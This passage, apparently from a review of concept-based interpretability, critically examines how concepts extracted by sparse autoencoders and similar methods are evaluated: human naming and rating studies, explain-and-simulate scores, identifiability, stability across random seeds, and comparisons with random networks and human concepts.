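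A correct answer can be weak evidence of which concept a participant saw. In one of their sample questions, the intruder was the only bird among the five images and also the only animal with a black coat. Two participants could both pick it while disagreeing about what the other four had in common.

Other researchers ask people how well they understand a concept. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier that makes its predictions from an SAE's codes. They designed its layers so that each concept's score is an exact sum of pixel contributions, which lets them highlight the pixels responsible. Between them, 38 volunteers rated 200 randomly chosen concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, on a five-point scale. For comparison, they rated 60 individual channels of a similar network without an SAE. Each item came with the ten images that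 activated it most.

The volunteers found the concepts far more interpretable than the channels. Highlighting the pixels also helped, particularly in the early layer, where it added about half a point on average. Ratings rose most for simple visual patterns that are hard to spot in a whole photograph. A concept for upward-facing curves, for example, gained 2.5 points. Part of the average gain may be a statistical artefact, because the published comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. With about four people in each of the study's ten groups, some concepts will have scored low by chance, and their ratings would tend to rise on a second showing even without highlighting.

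Ratings measure how well people feel they understand, and confidence did not predict accuracy among Kim and colleagues' crowd workers. But the FaCT ratings seem to track coherence. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues developed an automatic measure of coherence that uses a separate vision network to compare the highlighted regions across images. For late-layer concepts, this measure correlated positively with each of the 38 participants' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. The study is therefore good evidence that SAE concepts are more coherent than channels, but it did not test whether the volunteers would agree on names or could predict anything.

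### Shared names

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether people describe a concept with the same word. In each question, 30 people saw four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from images of the same class, and chose the set they found more meaningful. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words made up 77% of the descriptions.

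Whether 56% is a good result depends on what the other people wrote. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Nearly everyone had noticed the same region of the pictures, but someone using the first name would expect a different result for a photograph of a person seen from behind than someone using the second. The study also had no baseline for how often people would agree on a word for random segments.

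In the LCBM study, participants could describe a concept in one or two words or write "no pattern". De Santis and colleagues turned the answers into vectors with a language model and measured how similar the vectors were. Similarity was up to 0.35 higher for LCBM's concepts than for BotCL's. This method counts near-synonyms as agreement, but vague answers can score as high as precise ones. If all the participants had called a concept "animal", their agreement would have been perfect even if the concept responded only to bears.

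Naming concepts is much harder when the inputs are not pictures. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall et al., 2025) studied two networks, scGPT and scVI, whose inputs record how active each gene is in a single cell. The researchers trained SAEs on the networks' activations for 592,317 cells, most of them immune cells. Nobody can see what cells have in common by looking at thousands of gene activities, so the researchers first had to work out which genes mattered to each concept.

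They did this by comparing cells that activate a concept with very similar cells that don't. For each gene in an activating cell, they substituted the value from one of the similar cells and measured how far the concept's score fell. They averaged the results over the ten cells with the highest scores, using three similar cells for each, and ranked the genes. An immunology expert then examined the rankings for 20 randomly chosen concepts and 20 individual units from each network, without knowing which were which.

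The expert could interpret more of the concepts than of the units. Some were cell types, such as "cytotoxic lymphocyte", and others were processes, such as the secretion of chemokines (signalling proteins that attract immune cells). Claye and colleagues also used an automatic method, which checks whether the genes of a known biological pathway cluster near the top of a concept's ranking. The concepts did better than the units on this test too. But nearly half of the concepts had no interpretation from either the expert or the automatic method.

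Claye and colleagues suggest that some of these concepts may lie beyond current biological knowledge, and add that the expert needed reference sources their interface didn't include. Both explanations are plausible, but an uninterpreted concept could equally be an artefact of the SAE, and a naming test can't distinguish an artefact from a discovery. Only one expert named the concepts, so the study also can't show whether a second immunologist would have chosen the same names.

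### The explain-and-simulate score

A name is most useful if it tells people what a concept will do on new inputs. The explain-and-simulate score measures this by using a written description of a concept to predict its activations. Researchers introduced it in 2023 for language models, with a language model standing in for the human reader, since testing people on thousands of concepts would take too long. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in five steps:

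1. They train an SAE on the activations that a vision network produces for small patches of each photograph.
2. They divide each photograph into a grid of four by four squares. A captioning model describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. For one SAE unit, they take the ten photographs with the highest average activation. A language model, the explainer, reads the captions from five of them alongside the unit's real activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then writes one sentence about what the unit responds to.
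4. A second language model, the simulator, gets that sentence and the captions from the other five photographs and from five random ones. It predicts the unit's activation in all 160 squares. (Chiaburu and colleagues used the same model, Google's Gemma, for both roles.)
5. They calculate the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

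A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they don't track them at all. The random photographs are there to catch descriptions that are too broad, because a simulator given such a description would predict high activations for photographs that don't activate the unit.

The explainer described one unit in an SAE trained on bird photographs as responding to green vegetation, such as leaves and grass. The simulator's predictions scored 0.76. They were often too high (9 for squares of grass whose real activation was 5), but the score is a correlation, which ignores differences in scale. A bigger problem is that the description doesn't mention blue sky or white clouds, even though the explainer had seen a square showing them with an activation of 6, the same as for a leaf. So a description can score well while leaving out something that activates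 the unit strongly.

### Accurate reconstructions with low scores

Chiaburu and colleagues tested three SAE designs on three vision networks and three sets of photographs, 27 combinations in all. For each combination, they averaged the explain-and-simulate score over 200 of the 12,288 units, chosen because they were active often and strongly. They also calculated $R^2$, which is 1 when the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always giving their average.

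| SAE design | Share of codes active at once | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Mean explain-and-simulate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

Every SAE reconstructed the activations well, but none had a mean score above 0.44. The SAE with the worst reconstruction (0.89) had the second-best score (0.42). The single-cell study found a similar gap using a different method. Its SAEs all had an $R^2$ above 0.95, but nearly half the sampled concepts had no interpretation. These results make it hard to defend the common practice of judging an SAE by its reconstruction error.

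The low scores are weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because two of the three designs were not sparse in the usual sense. A TopK SAE with 20% of its codes active uses about 2,450 directions at once to rebuild an activation of at most 768 numbers. An accurate reconstruction is then unsurprising, and it hardly requires each direction to stand for one thing. The SAEs whose concepts Claye and colleagues showed to their expert had at most 80 active codes. The matching pursuit design, which had the highest scores, picks directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, and it stopped after 100.

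Chiaburu and colleagues trained six ReLU SAEs on two of the networks, across all three sets of photographs. In all six, the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary is 0.2111, about what random directions in a space of that size would have. Training therefore probably barely moved these dictionaries from their random starting points, in which case their scores are little evidence of what a well-trained SAE would find.

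The score also depends on the models that produce it. With the same SAE and photographs, it was 0.20 with a Gemma model of two billion parameters and 0.35 with one of 12 billion. Captions lose visual detail, and a fixed grid can cut a bird's head in half. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may therefore reflect a poor caption, explanation or simulation instead of an uninterpretable concept. The captions do carry information, since shuffling them reduced the score to about zero. The researchers also point out that newer models could process the photographs directly, without captions.

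### Automatic measures that disagree

If measures that are easier to compute agreed with the explain-and-simulate score, researchers could use them instead. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across the 27 SAEs and counted a correlation beyond ±0.6 as strong. Only three pairs of measures correlated that strongly, and only one of them in the expected direction. In that pair, sparser SAEs had dictionary directions that lay closer to real activations. Sparser SAEs also had more overlap between directions, although the linear representation hypothesis pairs sparse codes with nearly perpendicular directions.

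This last result needs some caution because the measure of overlap depends only on the two most similar directions in the dictionary, so a single duplicated pair pushes it to its maximum. The share of active codes also takes essentially three values, one per design, so any correlation with it mostly reflects differences between the three kinds of SAE.

The explain-and-simulate score did not correlate strongly with any of the others, including the monosemanticity score, which is also meant to measure interpretability. The monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. If $\tilde a_i$ is the unit's activation for image $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$ according to a separate network, then for $n$ images

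$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{l \neq i} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_l\,S_{il}.$$

The sum runs over all pairs of images, including images that do not activate the unit. Suppose a unit is fully active for 1% of the images, all identical, and inactive for the rest. It is as coherent as a unit can be, but only one pair in 10,000 contributes to the sum, so its score is about 0.0001. The formula gives higher scores to units that are active often, which may be why the sparsest design scored lowest on it and highest on explain-and-simulate.

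The two scores even conflict on whether an SAE helps. On the final layer of one network, the SAE's units had a higher explain-and-simulate score than the network's own units (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060). Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single automatic measure is enough to verify interpretability. That seems right, though part of the conflict probably comes from how the measures are built rather than from interpretability having several aspects.

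Measures for concepts that are named in advance have gaps too. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with phrases such as "yellow beak", finds matching regions in photographs and computes a direction for each phrase. It then scores each direction by its average similarity to the activations of other regions that show the same thing. The average excludes regions that don't show it, so a direction that matched every part of a bird equally well could still get a high score.

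### Checking the score against people

Chiaburu and colleagues ran a small study to test whether their language model behaves like a human reader. They chose two units from a matching pursuit SAE, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five photographs with a unit's activation marked on each square as low, medium or high, and wrote down what they thought the unit responded to. They then predicted the activations in ten new photographs. This took 25 minutes on average, which helps explain why the study covered only two units.

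Of the 21 participants, the researchers kept the 16 who had given a reasonably specific description of at least one unit. Most correctly identified the branches and the water, but they found it harder to predict the activations. Their average score was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Scores for water varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.31. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can name a concept correctly and still be unsure when it will be active.

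The researchers then asked whether the photographs that were hard for the language model were also hard for people. They left out six of the 20 photographs because the unit was inactive in every square, so no correlation could be calculated for them. Across the other 14, the correlation between the model's scores and the participants' was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

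The averages for whole SAEs are only meaningful if people struggle to understand units with low scores. Testing this would take many units, including some with low scores, not just more photographs. The study used two easy units, which the language model scored far above the 0.35 average for their SAE. So the study supports using the score as a rough guide to which photographs are difficult, but doesn't show whether it can rank concepts.

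### Usefulness

None of these studies tested whether understanding a concept helps people perform a task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test this. Participants studied a classifier's decisions together with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. Across 1,150 participants and three scenarios, the benefit of explanations varied widely between scenarios. But the study tested saliency maps and similar methods, not concepts.

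The CRAFT paper, whose method factorises the activations of image crops, tested its concepts on a benchmark of this kind and reported a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios. This test is more relevant than any intruder test to the claim that extracted concepts help people understand a network. It deserves repeating with SAEs, which produce far more concepts than a person could study in one session.

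In studies of people working with concept bottleneck models, users' corrections sometimes lowered accuracy. People had chosen and named these models' concepts beforehand, so familiar names were not enough to make the concepts useful.

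## Do the extracted concepts belong to the network or to the method?

A concept can be an artifact of the extraction method even if everyone would give it the same name. The method's training starts from random numbers, and the analyst chooses the penalties and the dictionary size. If another reasonable choice produces different concepts that fit the activations equally well, the analyst has little reason to say that either set belongs to the network.

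The technical name for this problem is identifiability. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, call a family of models identifiable if no two models in it predict the same distribution of data. This is usually too much to ask, because data cannot show whether "size" should be concept 1 or concept 2, or whether to measure it in centimetres or inches. The weaker condition they use is

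$$P_\theta(X) = P_{\theta'}(X) \implies \theta \sim \theta',$$

where $P_\theta(X)$ is the distribution of data that a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts, and $\sim$ means that two models differ only in harmless ways. Reordering the concepts or rescaling each one separately is harmless. Blending two concepts into one is not.

### Two concept sets for the same images

Suppose every image in a collection shows a disc whose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently. Each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating these two factors by 45 degrees gives

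$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Large bright discs score high on $u_1$, and large dim discs score high on $u_2$. Both new factors are Gaussian with variance 1. Their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}\,z_1 - \mathrm{Var}\,z_2)/2 = 0$, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original.

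Let $f$ be the process that turns a size and a brightness into an image. A second model can draw $u_1$ and $u_2$, undo the rotation and then apply $f$. It will produce the same images as the first model, equally often, so no number of unlabelled images could favour one model over the other. But the first model describes discs by size and brightness, while the second describes them by "large and bright" and "large and dim".

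Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that this ambiguity extends beyond Gaussian factors. They assume at least two independent factors with a probability density, a learner given only the observations, and no restriction on how the factors produce those observations. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations then mix every factor with every other while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. The proof stretches each factor until it is Gaussian, applies the rotation, then reverses the stretching. So an algorithm given only the images cannot determine whether it has found the original factors or a mixture of them.

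### What restores a unique answer

The theorem doesn't rule out methods that make more assumptions, such as restrictions on how the factors combine. If size and brightness are uniform instead of Gaussian, their values fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and independent factors cannot fill a diamond, because near a corner the value of one limits the value of the other. If the network also stores the two factors as a simple linear combination, the right axes can be found from the edges of the data. This doesn't work for Gaussian factors, because their values form a round cloud with no edges.

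Sparsity helps in a similar way. If most inputs contain only one of two concepts, most activations lie along two lines. Axes along those lines describe each of these inputs with a single non-zero code, while rotated axes need two. SAEs rely on this reasoning, which becomes unreliable when two concepts often occur together.

Data from several environments can also determine which axes are the original ones. Suppose the discs come from two cameras, and brightness has variance 1 with the first camera and 4 with the second. With the second camera, the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, so among all rotations only the original axes give independent factors for both cameras. More complicated mixing requires more variation between environments than this.

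Labels are the remaining option, and Fokkema and colleagues calculate how many are enough. Their guarantee requires no "interventions", which in their work means experiments that change one factor behind the data, such as brightening a disc without resizing it, and not a user's corrections. They start from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover hidden causes from raw data using assumptions like the ones above. They assume that such a method has already found variables $M_1, \dots, M_d$ that equal the human concepts up to order and a separate transformation of each. The labels then only have to show which variable is which concept. For each concept $C_i$, they fit a regression on all the learned variables at once,

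$$C_i = \sum_{j} \varphi(M_j)\,\beta_i^{j} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varphi$ allows curved relationships and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A penalty pushes the whole group of coefficients $\beta_i^{j}$ towards zero for any variable that the concept doesn't need, and the variable with the largest remaining group is the match. With $n$ labelled examples, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, so a long list of concepts costs few extra labels.

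The conditions are strict, however. In the simplest case, where each concept is a rescaled learned variable, the theorem requires the correlation between any two variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. For ten concepts, with noise a tenth as large as the signal and correlations below half that limit, the formula requires about 2,500 labelled examples to match all ten correctly with 95% confidence. Such bounds tend to be pessimistic, and Fokkema and colleagues report good experimental results with few labels, even when the learned variables were not fully separated. But many human concepts would be far too correlated to meet the theorem's condition. For instance, bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space both accompany arthritis, so they seldom vary independently.

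### Correct labels from wrong concepts

Task labels are often easier to get than concept labels, but they don't always determine the concepts. An example is the label $y = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present.

| True concepts ($c_1$, $c_2$) | True label | Concepts after inverting both | Label from inverted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
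| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A model that inverts both concepts still predicts every label correctly. The model can map each of the four true combinations of concepts to either of the two combinations with the same label, so there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to reach perfect label accuracy, only one of which is intended. In another, the model always reports $c_2$ as absent and uses $c_1$ to store the label. If two separate networks compute the concepts, each using only the evidence for its own concept, only the intended solution and the double inversion remain.

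*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such solutions, which it calls reasoning shortcuts. In neuro-symbolic models, a neural network predicts concepts and fixed logical rules derive the label from them. In the paper's main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The model can learn a "red light" concept that is also active for pedestrians, and it will still stop every time it should. Suppose the designers then let the car proceed in emergencies if no pedestrian is on the road. In an emergency, the same model might drive on when a pedestrian is there, because it has registered the pedestrian as a red light.

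Accuracy on the original task cannot reveal this mistake. Marconato and colleagues write that the risk depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the kinds of functions the network can learn, and the loss function. One countermeasure they list is training on several tasks at once. In the XOR example, adding a second label for $c_1 \text{ AND } c_2$ rules out the double inversion and cuts the 16 solutions to four. More than one remains because swapping the two concepts changes neither label. Concept labels would fix the problem directly, but according to the review, finding an effective remedy without high annotation costs is an open problem.

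Models that learn their concepts from the task alone, like the self-explaining networks, are even less constrained. Their rules are not fixed, so the label predictor can adapt to whatever concepts the rest of the model produces.

### Matching names afterwards

An analyst might let the model learn any concepts, then use a few labelled examples to find out what each one means. This works for the double inversion, because the examples would show that both concepts are reversed and flipping the scores corrects them. It cannot work for the model that stores the answer in $c_1$. That model gives the same scores to inputs with only the first concept and inputs with only the second, so renaming the concepts cannot separate these inputs.

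The rotated discs are a more misleading case. The score for "large and bright" has a correlation of 0.71 with both size and brightness. An analyst looking for "size" would find what seems a decent match, but the score would be wrong for every large dim disc. If the labelled examples contained only large bright discs and small dim ones, the match would look perfect.

Naming concepts after learning them requires each learned concept to be a one-to-one function of a single human concept, which Fokkema and colleagues assume before using any labels. It also requires labelled examples of the combinations on which the rival interpretations differ. An analyst with an unlabelled dictionary usually cannot confirm the first condition.

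### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A practical test of whether an SAE finds a unique set of concepts is to train it twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the directions of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a direction as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

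On the language model Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 directions each shared 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with 32,000 directions shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. SAEs with more directions overlapped less, and SAEs trained for longer overlapped more. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so "large and bright" would count as the same concept as "size". But it is still far above the similarity of unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

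Many of the unshared directions had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of how well descriptions separate activating text from other text. The direction paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and was described as responding to characters embedded within longer words. Shared directions had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that a second run would find the same concept.

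Despite these results, a unique best dictionary might exist that neither run reached. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights would improve. Experiments with known concepts suggest that training does miss better dictionaries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active codes per batch instead of per input, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%. The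 recovered directions were mostly the most common ones.

How much the disagreement between runs matters depends on what the unshared concepts do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 directions, on GPT-2, a small language model. About 52% of the directions were stable (matched in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (matched in at most 5%). The runs agreed more than those in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder weights had to match.

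The researchers then tested the effect of removing directions from the SAE. Removing stable directions worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's prediction of the next word far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. Descriptions of the unstable directions were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable directions. These results count against the most pessimistic reading of the seed experiments, because most of what the SAE contributes comes from concepts that other runs also find. However, an explanation built on one particular direction could still rest on an unstable one.

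Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable directions are more than noise. In an artificial example, they placed 20 of 100 true concepts in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while directions for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs did recover the plane itself. This is the rotation problem again, since many sets of axes describe the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one run span approximately the same subspace as those from another. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space and would therefore contain much of any random direction too.

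More training reduced the share of unstable directions to about 8%, where it levelled off. The design of the SAE had a larger effect. In a ReLU SAE, only 0.3% of directions were unstable, but it explained less of the variance (83%) than a TopK SAE with a similar number of active codes (89%).

### Making the runs agree

Vision models have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of about 0.5 between matched directions in TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on the image network DINOv2. Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts survive a change of seed and the rest are new. The average alone cannot show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every direction had rotated by 60 degrees. Paulo and Belrose found two clear groups in language models, which makes Fel and colleagues' interpretation more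 plausible.

Their remedy borrows from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994 that describes data through extreme examples. An ordinary SAE can point a dictionary direction anywhere. An archetypal SAE has to build its dictionary $D$ from the activations $A$ themselves:

$$D = WA, \qquad W \geq 0, \quad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1.$$

Each concept is thus a weighted average of real activations and lies within the region the data occupy. Fel and colleagues report that this constraint makes SAEs about as stable as older factorisation methods. A relaxed version, which lets concepts lie slightly outside the region, also reconstructs activations as well as the best standard SAEs.

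The constraint relies on each concept sometimes appearing nearly alone in the data. Suppose that two pure concepts lie along the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the data contain only the mixtures (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). No weighted average of those three points lies along either axis, so a strict archetypal SAE could not learn the pure concepts, though it might learn the same wrong ones in every run.

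Another remedy is to train several SAEs and keep what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the directions most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This method takes several training runs, but it doesn't require concepts to lie near the data.

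Agreement is evidence about the network only if the runs are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Another group had matched concepts between the collection's SAEs for neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

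### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if an SAE were perfectly stable, its concepts would still depend on how many directions the analyst chose. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions. They wanted to know whether larger dictionaries converge on a canonical set of concepts, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to split further).

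To test completeness, they added directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new direction adds information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it gets worse, the SAE now represents the same information twice. The SAE with 1,536 directions had 657 that were unlike any in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs therefore leave some concepts out, as well as representing others too coarsely.

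Other directions in the larger SAEs were variations on what the smaller ones already had. Some were narrower versions of a single broad concept, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Others resembled several concepts and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with shapes that come in three colours and three forms. A small dictionary with six directions, one for each colour and each form, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary with nine directions, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty on active codes therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though it has learned nothing new about colour or form.

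The researchers tested whether real concepts can be split in this way by training a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 more basic ones, using an average of four for each. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original concept from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

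This shows that many directions are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the parts are the network's real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so much of "Einstein" lies outside the listed parts. Choosing the right concept from five options was also fairly easy, because the four wrong ones were picked at random.

Splitting is also less worrying than disagreement between seeds. People use "animal", "dog" and "poodle" without asking which is the true concept, and a network might well represent several levels of generality too. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, which is sensible as long as nobody presents the result as a complete list of the network's concepts.

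### Random networks and random dictionaries

If concepts come from what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should not yield good ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with randomised weights. Pythia models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE scored similarly on reconstruction and on automatically written descriptions.

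A likely explanation is that random networks preserve much of the structure of their input. If a word always produces similar activations, an SAE can devote a direction to it, and a description of that direction will predict its activity well. The concept is then a real feature of the text, not something the network has learned. This control doesn't rule out more abstract concepts in the trained network's SAE, because directions that track single words can have the same average score as directions that track ideas. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness directly and routinely including random networks as a comparison.

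Stability across seeds separates the two cases better. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The trained network gave a large, stable set of concepts over a wide range of matching thresholds. The random network's concepts were mostly unstable, even though their descriptions could still score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at random values. The second let them turn by up to 37 degrees from random starting points. The third kept the encoder weights fixed, so chance determined which inputs activate each direction most. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer, with 160 codes active.

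| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a named concept with one direction | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder almost fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test finds the direction that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it does so. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes the codes for a word like "Paris" so that the language model places it in Japan but still gives French as its language. On descriptions, the version with an almost fixed decoder scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

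Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing such tests is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. This is convincing for the detection test, because among tens of thousands of directions, a few will track almost any property by chance. They also observed that after 5% of its training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points.

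But the handicapped versions are less random than they appear. A direction that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with an entirely new concept, which is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 18 degrees, the scores for detection and editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68, so the freedom to turn doesn't fully explain them. Fixing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines when a concept is active and therefore how well a description fits it. When the encoder was fixed instead, only about 30% of the directions had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

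The paper's main comparison also uses whichever handicapped version did best on each test, and no single version matches the trained SAE on every test. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across three layers of two language models. They were also significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on detection and editing, even though each version was run only three times.

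The editing scores also need a different baseline. They average how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE's 0.72 is therefore a clear success, and the fixed decoder's 0.55 is close to failure. At a later layer of the same model, even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, which suggests that the edits there hardly worked for any version.

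## How do learned concepts compare with human concepts?

A concept that reappears in every training run may still not match anything people have a word for. The most direct test is to change one familiar property of an input, keep the others fixed, and record which learned scores change. With pictures of discs, a researcher could vary the size at constant brightness, then the brightness at constant size. The results can point to four kinds of relation between learned and human concepts.

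| Relation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One learned concept matches one human concept | A score that follows size | The score moves steadily in one direction with size and ignores everything else |
| One human concept spreads over several learned ones | Separate directions for Monday, Tuesday and so on | Several scores together predict the human concept much better than any one of them |
| One learned concept covers several human ones | "Large and bright" | The score moves when either property changes and the other stays fixed |
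| A learned concept has no human counterpart | A pattern in chess that no player has named | Known properties predict the score badly, but it recurs across training runs and affects the output |

These tests need inputs that have one of the properties without the other. Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which every digit has its own colour, has no such inputs, so testing on it cannot show whether a score for "2" depends on the shape or the colour.

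Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, used the same images to check whether the learned vector for each digit lay closest to the vector for its colour. This was always true of concept activation vectors, the kind TCAV uses. In a concept embedding model, a bottleneck model that gives each concept a vector instead of a single score, it was true for only 87% of concepts on average. Raman and colleagues count this as a failure to capture a known relationship, but a model that keeps shape and colour apart may be closer to human concepts, because people treat the two as different however often they coincide. Their results for bird photographs are more worrying, because the relationships between concept vectors changed considerably with the random seed.

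The fourth relation is the hardest to establish, because when known properties predict a score poorly, the researcher may have left an ordinary property off the list.

### Whose concepts?

The comparison also depends on whose concepts are used. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a concept is interpretable only to a particular person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but the word means nothing to the patient. They therefore treat the person as a second observer who describes the same inputs in her own concepts. These concepts need not be the physical causes of what she sees. For example, most people judge an apple by its redness without knowing the biology of ripening.

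Marconato and colleagues define alignment through a game of transferring names. Imagine that the person has a knob for each of her concepts and can watch the learned scores as she turns it. If she can work out which score belongs to which knob, she can give the score that concept's name. In the simplest case, where she can turn each knob without moving the others, alignment requires every learned score $M_j$ to have the form

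$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is a single human concept and $N_j$ is independent noise. The score must stay the same when other concepts change. It must also, on average, either always rise or always fall as its own concept increases.

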